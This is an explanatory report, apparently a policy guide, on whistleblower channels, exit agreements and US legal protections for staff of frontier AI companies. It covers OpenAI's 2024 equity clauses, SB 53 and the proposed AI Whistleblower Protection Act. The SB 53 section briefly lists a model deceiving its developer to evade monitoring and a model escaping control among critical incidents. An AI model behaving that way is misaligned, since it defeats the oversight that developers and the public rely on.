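Using the channel can also lead to retaliation. According to AIWI, 95% of SEC-documented retaliation cases involved people who first reported internally. That is partly because most people report internally first. But if 75% of all reporters did so and they suffered 95% of the retaliation, their risk was about six times that of people who went straight to the SEC: (0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3. This ratio is only a rough guide, since the two percentages describe different groups. A higher risk for internal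 reporters makes sense, because an employer can't easily punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about.

Tips reveal wrongdoing that other controls miss. Ganz and Koch credit whistleblowers with finding 40% of fraud, more than twice the share found by internal audit. Surveys of fraud examiners give similar figures for tips of all kinds, but only about half of those tips come from employees. Customers and suppliers send many of the others, and they are unlikely to notice a flaw in an unreleased model.

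The best evidence on internal reports comes from a 2020 study at George Washington University, which AIWI cites. It analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies and found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This is probably because managers heard about problems while they could still fix them. However, well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws, and this kind of study can't fully separate the two explanations. Counting fines and lawsuits also misses dangers that break no law.

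AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Among those that had lost money to misconduct, a third uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. EQS sells reporting software, and a company can count only the losses it knows about, so the true share is probably lower.

### Why ratings mostly measure promises

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Meta 2.2 out of 10. By the summer of 2026, Meta's score had risen to 4.7, after it answered the survey but did not publish its policy. Some of the rise may reflect real improvements, but a company can gain points by describing its system to the raters even if no employee has had a better experience of it.

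Raters can also misread a document. The 2026 index gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI promised this in its January policy. Full marks on this point would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's. The index also gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI could find no such process in the same policy. The scores are so sensitive to interpretation that the order of the top three companies means very little.

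The same problem affects ratings of safety frameworks. For example, Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, but a company can withdraw a promise before it becomes hard to keep. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The institute's July 2026 report ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely for the breadth of its testing. The institute had stopped collecting evidence before that month's break-in at Hugging Face, but readers could not have learned from its ranking that OpenAI was monitoring some of its tests poorly.

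The institute tries to correct for this by also examining how companies have treated critics. It concluded that Meta undermined its reasonable policy score by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. Such cases are better evidence than a policy, but the institute can count only disputes that become public. Ratings still help show what is missing. Every company in the index scored 0 for tracking whether its system works, and an employee or investor can ask the company why.

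### Testing a channel from outside

A reviewer with the company's permission can learn much more than a rater. The compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose could include the reporting channel. The reviewer would pick closed cases at random and check whether the reporter got each monthly update, the directors received the report and engineers made the promised fix. If an outside firm receives the reports, its count should match the number that reached the directors. If the firm received twelve reports and the board papers listed nine, somebody inside the company would have removed or lost three.

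Interviews can reach people who never filed a report. The reviewer should choose names from the payroll, not from a list supplied by managers, and include people who left in the past year. Each person needs a written promise that the company will not enforce confidentiality terms over what they say in the interview. Asking "Who would you tell if your manager hid a test result?" will reveal more than asking whether the company has a good safety culture.

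The most direct way to test the channel is to submit an invented but realistic concern. A director authorises the test, and the reviewer sends the report anonymously without telling the people who run the channel. The reviewer then records how long the first reply took, whether someone with technical knowledge read the report, and whether anyone tried to identify the author. If the channel loses one report in five, five test reports have a 67% chance of exposing the fault (1 − 0.8⁵), and ten have an 89% chance. Staff should not try this by themselves because they may not be protected. OpenAI's policy, for example, doesn't protect people who raise concerns they know to be false. The director should reveal each test before it delays a release or casts suspicion on a real employee.

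Companies can easily publish response times without exposing anyone, but they can also choose a flattering measure. If a company acknowledges eight of ten reports within a day and never answers the other two, its average response time, counting only the answered reports, is under a day. A board should ask for the share answered by the deadline, which in this example is 80%. It should also ask separately about reports on executives, which are the most likely to stall.

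### When nobody reports anything

In a large company, a year without reports more often means that staff don't know about the channel or don't trust it than that all is well, though a board may assume the latter. Suppose employees come across 20 serious worries a year that they can't settle with their managers. If they report each one with a probability of 20%, the chance of a year with no reports is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If they are afraid and the probability is only 2%, the chance is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A year with no reports is therefore nearly 60 times as likely when staff are afraid.

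A lack of reports means less in a small company, or over a single quarter. If only two such worries arose all year, even the more open company would have a 64% chance of receiving no reports. Managers may also have dealt with problems before anyone needed the channel, which a board can check by looking for concerns in meeting notes and the findings log. If it finds none there either, the board should commission interviews and test reports. It should expect more reports after it repairs a channel, and should not treat the increase as evidence that the company has become more dangerous.

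## Writing confidentiality and exit agreements that leave staff free to report

Staff may also keep quiet because of agreements they signed. Confidentiality terms are standard in the technology industry, and people often sign more when they leave, usually in return for severance pay. A board can read all of its company's standard contracts in a day or two, so these agreements are easier to fix than fear or mistrust.

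### What each clause does

Six kinds of clause can keep staff from reporting a danger, though each also has an ordinary business use.

| Clause | Effect on staff | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure | They can't share confidential information | Protects trade secrets and customer data |
| Non-disparagement | They can't criticise the company, even with public facts | Ends a dispute in which both sides have made accusations |
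| Secrecy about the agreement | They can't reveal its terms, or even that it exists | Keeps the size of a settlement private |
| Forced arbitration | They must take disputes to a private arbitrator, not a court | Often saves time and legal fees |
| Notice to the employer | They must tell the company before speaking to officials | Lets lawyers contest an excessive demand for documents |
| Waiver of awards | They give up any government reward for reporting | Makes a financial settlement final |

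A duty to notify the company can undermine an investigation. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The officials said some people with this duty would speak to the FTC only after telling the company under investigation, which could then prepare its answers. They said others limited or refused cooperation because of their agreements.

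Secrecy and arbitration clauses make it less likely that former staff will challenge the other clauses in their agreements. Two former colleagues who aren't allowed to mention their agreements can't find out that they signed the same terms. If one challenges a clause in private arbitration and wins, the other may never hear that the clause was void.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

OpenAI combined several of these clauses with a threat to cancel equity that staff had already earned. According to company documents that Vox published in May 2024, anyone leaving with vested equity had 60 days to sign a general release, which gives up the right to sue, or they would lose the equity. The agreement also banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, according to Vox's first report, quoted by Willison (2024).

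Staff had little time to get advice. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for another week or two. A company representative told one person who asked for more time that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, with nearly $2 million at stake, and said so on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Vox also described a former employee who declined to sign and sought a lawyer. OpenAI stopped telling this person that it could cancel his shares and wrote instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers.

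Vox broke the story on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published documents that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the holding company that manages staff equity. They let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could take part in share sales. Altman is responsible for the terms because he signed them, but executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision.

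On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). It also said it would drop those terms from its standard exit papers. The release excluded mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering a majority of past employees. Those with mutual agreements were probably senior enough to negotiate, and some of them may have known the most.

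The memo also left open whether OpenAI could exclude critics from share sales. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, complained about this in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A spokesperson had told Vox only that the company expected no change to its practice of letting former staff sell at the same price.

In June, anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, and on 1 July their lawyers urged its chair to investigate. A central allegation, as summarised by Whistleblower Network News, was that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. The lawyers also alleged that staff had needed the company's consent to share confidential information with federal authorities and had waived their right to whistleblower awards. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges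 OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, the firm wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for all improper ones, and make it tell past and current staff of their right to report.

Five senators also asked OpenAI to remove any remaining terms that could penalise staff for raising concerns, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and for how many times staff had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected reports to any government agency and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, a broader statement than the one it made in May. It had not yet given Grassley's staff the agreements when the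 Press Herald published the story in August.

The SEC does not seem to have announced any outcome of the complaint. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC often closes investigations without saying so, so its silence does not clear OpenAI. Within a week, press coverage had already achieved much of what the complaint asked for.

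### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo's public refusal also led to the open letter of 4 June 2024, according to AIWI. The signatories of the letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, were eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

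1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
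4. It will not retaliate against anyone who publicly shares confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. But they did not say how to tell when a process has failed, or who should decide. A company could reasonably fear that any employee who lost an argument would declare the process a failure and go public.

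Companies have made the most progress on the first demand. OpenAI met much of it in May 2024, before the letter appeared. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. In its October 2024 safety framework, it promised not to use such terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have made a similar public promise, and Meta has enforced such terms against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

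Several companies now take anonymous reports, as called for in the second demand, but under OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies these go to people inside the company, not to a regulator or an independent organisation. OpenAI's policy of protecting reports to government agencies meets part of the third demand. Its protection for wider disclosure looks less certain after the disputed dismissals of 2026. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) treats those dismissals as a sign that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. No frontier developer appears to have accepted the fourth demand.

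### Why unenforceable clauses still silence people

American courts often refuse to enforce a contract that stops someone from reporting a crime, and the FTC has declared that terms impeding its investigations are unenforceable. An employee with no legal training doesn't know this when she reads in her agreement that she may tell "no one". Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said broad or unclear agreements discourage disclosure, even when no court would enforce them.

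Two of the specialists said that lawyers' fees may deter staff from checking what they have signed. An employee who learns that she would probably win may still fear a lawsuit, because the company can spend far more on it than she can. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of being sued may be enough to silence her even if the suit would fail.

GAO's evidence comes from interviews with officials at four agencies and with six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. It explains how the clauses work but can't show how many reports they prevent. Researchers have better measurements of the effects of non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join a competitor. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers and found that those with non-compete clauses changed jobs less often, even in states that do not enforce the clauses. Many gave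 the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Reporting an employer is a different decision from changing jobs, but in both cases people act on what they think their contract means.

### The SEC's rule against silencing clauses

Declaring a clause void helps only people who are willing to test it. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, goes further by forbidding any action that impedes someone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to impede such contact. Sayidali and colleagues explain that imposing such an agreement violates the rule even if nobody is silenced.

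The SEC brought its first such case in 2015 against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one the statement had stopped from reporting, but KBR paid $130,000 and agreed to contact employees who had signed. In 2016 BlueLinx, a building-products distributor, paid $265,000 over severance terms that required employees to notify the company and waive whistleblower awards.

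The SEC imposed the record penalty, $18 million, in January 2024 on J.P. Morgan Securities, which had asked some clients to sign confidentiality terms before it paid them to settle complaints. The terms let clients answer the SEC's questions but not approach it themselves. According to GAO, the SEC brought 11 cases over attempts to impede whistleblowers in fiscal 2024, the most in any year, and had brought 32 in total by that November. The SEC still uses the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports a fine against the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged whistleblowing.

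The rule applies to any "person", so an AI company that sells shares privately can break it without being listed on a stock exchange. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made staff waive awards, even though the same agreements let them report to the government. A listing makes the rule more useful to AI staff, because a listed company makes more statements to investors that a test result might contradict. Anthropic is now listed, and OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing in June 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*.

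But the rule protects only contact with the SEC about securities violations. It would not cover an agreement that stopped an evaluator from telling a health agency about a biological danger, unless the company had also misled investors about the danger. The SEC can fine a company but can't give a dismissed employee her job back. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make waivers of the rights it grants unenforceable, but it would not penalise a company for writing them.

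Fines alone deter a company from using a silencing clause only if it expects them to cost more than the clause saves. Suppose ten employees each discover something they could report, and a silencing clause lowers each one's chance of reporting from 50% to 30%. The clause then prevents two reports on average. If each report would have cost the company $4 million in fines and delays, the clause saves it $8 million. An $18 million fine would outweigh that only if the company had more than a 44% chance of having to pay it. A $225,000 fine would not outweigh it even if the company were certain to be caught. The numbers are invented, and they leave out bad publicity, which made OpenAI change its terms.

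### Trade-secret immunity and its limits

An employee who gives an official a confidential test log may be disclosing a trade secret, and her employer could sue her for that even if she had signed no agreement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects her if she discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal. If she sues over retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files any document containing it under seal.

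Confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants are supposed to mention this immunity, but a company loses little by leaving it out. It faces no fine, though it can't collect extra damages or legal fees from the person who signed in a federal trade-secret case.

The immunity does not cover a report to a journalist or an outside evaluator, or a report about a danger that breaks no law. It applies to claims under trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. It does not protect someone who broke into a system to get the evidence. Even an employee who goes only to a lawyer may have to prove her purpose in court. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a suit by the insurer Unum against an employee who took documents and gave them to his lawyer. The judge wanted evidence of what was in them and how he meant to use them.

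An AI company can remove much of this uncertainty itself. Because the secrets belong to the company, it can promise in the contract not to sue over a confidential report about a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

### What companies need to keep secret

Frontier developers have strong reasons to keep some information secret. If a model's weights leaked, a rival could obtain the product of a very expensive training run, and a hostile state could remove the safeguards. The company could dismiss or sue whoever leaked the weights, but it couldn't retrieve every copy. A description of a training method may be almost as valuable to a competitor with its own computing power.

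Insiders do steal AI trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with companies in China. Later that year prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

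An honest employee in a hurry may not notice that a test log reveals a training method or a way around a safeguard. This is a good reason to send confidential evidence only to people who can protect it. Government agencies get hacked too, so a company can fairly object to an employee sending an agency a copy of a model's weights.

These reasons justify strict non-disclosure terms for a defined set of material, but not a ban on criticism based on public facts, because such criticism gives a rival nothing to copy. A non-disparagement clause is also unlikely to deter someone willing to commit espionage. Companies can separately argue that mutual non-disparagement terms can protect a departing employee from damaging remarks by her old managers. Terms with an exception for safety concerns would still protect her.

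### Redrafting an overbroad clause

An overbroad exit agreement might bar an employee from ever disclosing anything about the company's business or saying anything negative about it. It might also require her to tell the company's lawyers before speaking to any official, and to keep the agreement secret. If she broke these terms, the agreement would let the company cancel her vested shares or refuse to let her sell them.

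A narrower version could read:

> 1. You will keep confidential the company's model weights, source code, training methods, test records, unreleased plans and customer data.
> 2. You may report a suspected violation of law, or what you reasonably believe is a serious danger to the public, to any government agency or legislator. You do not need to tell the company or ask its permission, and you may keep any award for the report.
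> 3. A report under term 2 may include the confidential information needed to understand it, if you send it in confidence. The company asks you to describe model weights instead of copying them.
> 4. You may show your own lawyer this agreement and any document relevant to your concern, in confidence.
> 5. You may reveal the terms of this agreement, and you may criticise the company without using information covered by term 1.
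> 6. The company will not sue you, or cancel or restrict the sale of your vested equity, for anything that terms 2 to 5 allow.

| What the former employee wants to do | Overbroad version | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the SEC that the company misled investors about a test | Forbidden, though a court would probably not enforce the ban | Allowed |
| Tell an agency about a danger that breaks no law | Forbidden, and a court might enforce the ban | Allowed |
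| Show her own lawyer a test log | Forbidden, though the trade-secret immunity may protect her | Allowed |
| Criticise the company's published safety policy | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Give a journalist an unpublished test log | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sell the model weights to a rival | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In Term 3, the company asks staff not to copy the weights but doesn't forbid it, because restricting what they may send to the SEC could break Rule 21F-17. An agency that needs the weights can demand them from the company. The company would also have to add the notice of trade-secret immunity and have a lawyer check the wording against state law. California's Silenced No More Act, for example, requires separation agreements with non-disparagement terms to state that employees may discuss conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful.

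The journalist's case is the hardest, and there the narrower version falls short of the Right to Warn letter's fourth demand. A company unwilling to let staff publish test logs could still let them say publicly that they had reported a serious danger and received no adequate answer within, say, 30 days. Such a statement would alert lawmakers without revealing a secret. But it could also damage a company that had dealt with the problem, so the company would need to be free to reply.

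A company should also offer new money for a release, such as severance pay, and let staff keep their vested equity whether or not they sign. California requires employers to allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer on many separation agreements, so OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have been long enough to be legal. Federal law gives people aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider a release that covers age-discrimination claims. A company could give everyone 21 days and pay for two hours with a lawyer of their choice. At $800 an hour, the legal advice would cost $160,000 for 100 leavers.

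### Finding clauses already in force

A new template does not release people who signed the old one. The company should send each of them a signed release from the terms it has dropped, because a memo saying it does not plan to enforce those terms would let it change its mind later. It should also release people with mutual agreements, at least so that they can raise safety concerns.

Whoever reviews the contracts should check more than the exit papers, because OpenAI's powers over vested equity were in a holding company's documents. Share plans, settlements and contracts with outside evaluators can contain similar terms. The reviewer should also search emails to departing staff for mentions of equity, because a company can remove a threat from the contract and still make it in a message.

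Grassley's question about permission is a useful test of whether staff understand their rights. If six employees asked the legal department last year whether they could speak to a regulator, at least six thought they might need its consent. A count of zero is harder to interpret, because staff who believe the answer is no may not ask. The board could have an outside firm ask 20 people who recently left whether they are allowed to report a danger to a government agency. If eight say no or that they don't know, the company still has a silencing problem, even if its contracts now allow such reports.

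## Finding out which disclosures United States law protects

A company can promise not to sue an employee over a report and still fire her for making it. To challenge the dismissal, she needs a law that covers her report, and she should find it before she sends anything. No single American law protects everyone who reports wrongdoing at a private company. LawAI describes a mix of federal statutes for particular industries and subjects, state statutes that vary widely, and court rulings against dismissals that violate "public policy". It is safer to rely on a statute, because the court rulings depend so heavily on the facts of each case that even a lawyer may be unable to predict the outcome.

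### Three questions

An employee can check any statute by asking three questions.

1. Who is speaking? Her employer, her duties, the state she works in and whether anyone pays her can all matter.
2. What is the report about? It may concern a broken law, a danger to the public, deceived investors or her own working conditions.
3. Who will receive it? Most statutes list the permitted recipients, and journalists are seldom among them.

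A single statute has to cover all three answers. An employee in San Francisco can't combine the California law that covers her workplace with the part of New York's law that covers dangers.

| Law | Who is speaking | About what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | A violation of any law or regulation | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
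| SB 53 (California) | A frontier developer's employees with duties for severe risks | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with similar duties who can investigate |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor, then a public body such as an agency or legislature |
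| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Staff of listed companies and of some of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, a member of Congress, or a manager or colleague who can investigate |
| Federal contractor law | Employees of companies with federal contracts | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or misconduct related to a contract | Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials, or a manager who can investigate |
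| National Labor Relations Act (federal) | Most employees below supervisor, acting together | Pay and working conditions | Each other, managers, agencies and, within limits, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed, federal) | Employees and paid contractors, current or former | A breach of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security around advanced AI | An agency, a member of Congress, or a manager or colleague who can act |

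These laws protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds for her belief, except for the labour law, which works differently.

### General laws already in force

California's section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of any federal, state or local law, so an evaluator can use it whether her company has misled customers or broken an export rule. It applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, so the company can't argue that she was only doing her work. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that it also covers a report to someone who already knows about the violation. Its main limits are that it doesn't protect independent contractors or cover reports of dangers that no law forbids.

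New York's section 740 protects an employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if she cannot name a broken rule. Before going to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or her supervisor already knows and will not act. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states, but LawAI points to a similar standard in Illinois. Several frontier developers have New York offices, so colleagues at the same company may have quite different rights depending on where they work.

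New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators removed a whistleblower section from an early draft, and the final law relies on section 740 instead. The act still helps staff because they can report violations of the duties it places on developers. The amended act closely follows California's SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days.

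The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers staff of listed companies, which now include Anthropic as well as Meta and Google's parent. Their disclosure has to involve securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of an SEC rule, as Bloomberg Government explains. A memo about a dangerous model probably isn't enough, but one showing that the company told investors the model had passed a test it had failed might be. Staff of unlisted companies have narrower protection under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which covers people who report a securities violation to the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act does not protect people who told only their managers.

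Staff of a company that sells AI to the federal government may have some protection for reporting dangers. A federal law on contractors protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and a parallel law covers defence contracts. The wording on danger does not mention the contract, though a court might still require a connection to it. Nobody seems to have tested either law on an unreleased AI model, so an employee could try to argue that the law applies but could not rely on being protected.

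The National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union, and to take such complaints to the press. It does not cover supervisors, senior managers or independent contractors, and this leaves out most heads of evaluation teams. It protects an employee acting alone only if she is speaking for colleagues or trying to get them to act with her.

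The National Labor Relations Act protects complaints about working conditions better than warnings about public danger. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nursing-home employees who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, on the grounds that they were worried about the residents and not about their own conditions. Evaluators who jointly complain that release deadlines force them to work 80-hour weeks therefore have a stronger claim than those who jointly complain that the model is unsafe. The same reasoning would give the Right to Warn letter's demands about vested pay more protection than its warnings about AI.

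### What SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in an online collection of AI legislation, limits the law's own protection to the same "covered employees" who can use its internal process. Their duties must concern the risk of critical safety incidents, which include:

- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death, injury or property damage;
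- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An evaluator who tests models for bioweapons risks and a security specialist who protects the model weights are clearly covered, but a salesperson is not. An infrastructure engineer who is sometimes on call to stop a training run may or may not be covered. If the company had sent her the notice of rights that covered employees must receive, that would be good evidence that it considered her covered. A company could remove the doubt by writing a duty to address these risks into the job description of everyone who works with unreleased models.

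A covered employee can report either a danger or a violation. The danger must be "specific and substantial", and the risk must be foreseeable, material and catastrophic. The law sets the catastrophic threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

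The definition does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. It also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful activity by the federal government. LawAI, commenting on an early draft, gave the example of a model that could guide terrorists in building conventional explosives. The enacted list of weapons would not cover that case either, even if the bombs killed many people.

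A threshold based on the size of one incident can also exclude the worse of two dangers. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of causing an accident that kills 20 people, and another has a 1% chance of causing one that kills 100. The first model would cause 6 deaths on average and the second would cause 1, yet only the second could meet the threshold. The threshold makes more sense as a way to limit the law to events too large for ordinary safety and liability rules to handle.

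The bill was narrow partly for political reasons. LawAI thought its drafters wanted to minimise controversy, and the early draft LawAI examined had an even higher threshold of 100 people. A California Assembly committee analysis recorded that Anthropic supported the bill, two industry groups opposed it, and three more opposed it unless legislators amended it. Some groups may have changed their positions after the late amendments.

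Reports of violations have no such threshold. A covered employee can report any breach of SB 53's transparency rules, including these:

- A large frontier developer fails to publish a safety framework, or does not follow the one it has published.
- It releases a new model without publishing summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.
- It does not send the state's Office of Emergency Services its regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models.
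- Any frontier developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and reasonably.
- Any frontier developer fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The rule on false statements matters most for evaluators. Many of them will never find a danger that clearly threatens 50 people, but they will know when a published summary of bioweapon tests leaves out the bad results.

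SB 53's own protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services is not on that list, though an employee might naturally write to it because it accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. If she does so about a danger that breaks no law, she may lose her protection. A report to a compliance officer inside the company may also be unprotected if the officer has no risk duties and no authority over her. Copying in her own manager would solve that problem, unless the manager is the subject of the report.

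Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, though the attorney general may share them with legislators, the governor or other agencies after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the attorney general must also publish an annual report with anonymised information on the employee reports reviewed, which should give the first public indication of how often staff use the law.

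### Is breaking a safety framework now illegal?

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that breaches its framework therefore violates a state statute, so section 1102.5 can protect an employee who reports the breach.

SB 53 preserves section 1102.5, including the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations of the new rules. A company could still argue that the legislature deliberately limited SB 53's protection to risk staff, so other employees should not get similar protection through the older law. No court seems to have decided the question yet, but SB 53's text gives the employee much the better argument.

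This may matter to more people than SB 53's own protection. If a company has 5,000 employees in California and 200 of them have risk duties, only those 200 can use the protection for reports of catastrophic danger, but all 5,000 are protected if they report a suspected breach of the framework to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. So an engineer who reports that someone skipped a promised test is protected even if testing isn't her job.

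Her protection depends on how the company wrote its framework. An employee can see the company break a promise such as "We will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release," but not a statement as loose as "We may consider pausing development." The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a promise about bias or children's mental health may not count even if it appears in the same document. A company with lower revenue has no duty to follow a framework, but it still breaks the law if it makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

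SB 53's fines already give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, and this arrangement adds another, because staff can report a breach of any precise promise. Companies can also reasonably complain that section 1102.5 has no exception for trivial breaches, so a report about one late form could be protected. But the protection only stops the company from punishing the employee, and the attorney general is unlikely to sue over a late form.

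A company can also weaken its framework. If the change is material, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can see what it dropped. An employee should save a dated copy of the framework that was in force when the suspected breach happened, because the company's website may no longer show the sentence she needs to quote.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

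SB 53 does not protect an employee in Texas, or one in California who finds a serious danger below the law's threshold. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover both. Congress has often written whistleblower laws for one industry at a time, and Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* groups the bill with earlier examples, including a 1978 law on nuclear energy. Senator Coons's stated reason for the bill is that technology companies know much more about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

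The bill would apply to any business that pays people for work, with no minimum computing power or revenue. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a security weakness that could let someone steal technology at or beyond the state of the art. It would also protect them if they report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors and map software.

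An employee would need only a reasonable belief that she was reporting one of these things. She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, her own supervisor, or a colleague she reasonably believes can investigate or act. No contract could waive these rights, and an agreement to use private arbitration could not stop her from bringing a claim. The bill would not protect a report to a journalist, an outside evaluator or the public.

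Courts have worked out much of what "substantial and specific danger" means, because it is already the standard for federal employees. Teresa Chambers, a police chief, told a newspaper that short staffing was endangering the public in Washington's parks and on a nearby parkway. In her case, a federal appeals court in 2010 listed three things to consider: how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Chambers did not have to show that 50 people might die, and she won her job back the following year.

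AI evaluators with test results are more likely to meet these criteria. "The model gave working attack instructions in 14 of 50 attempts, and we release it on Monday" addresses likelihood and timing, and an expert can judge how serious the danger is. A general warning that "systems like this could one day escape human control" would probably not meet the criteria.

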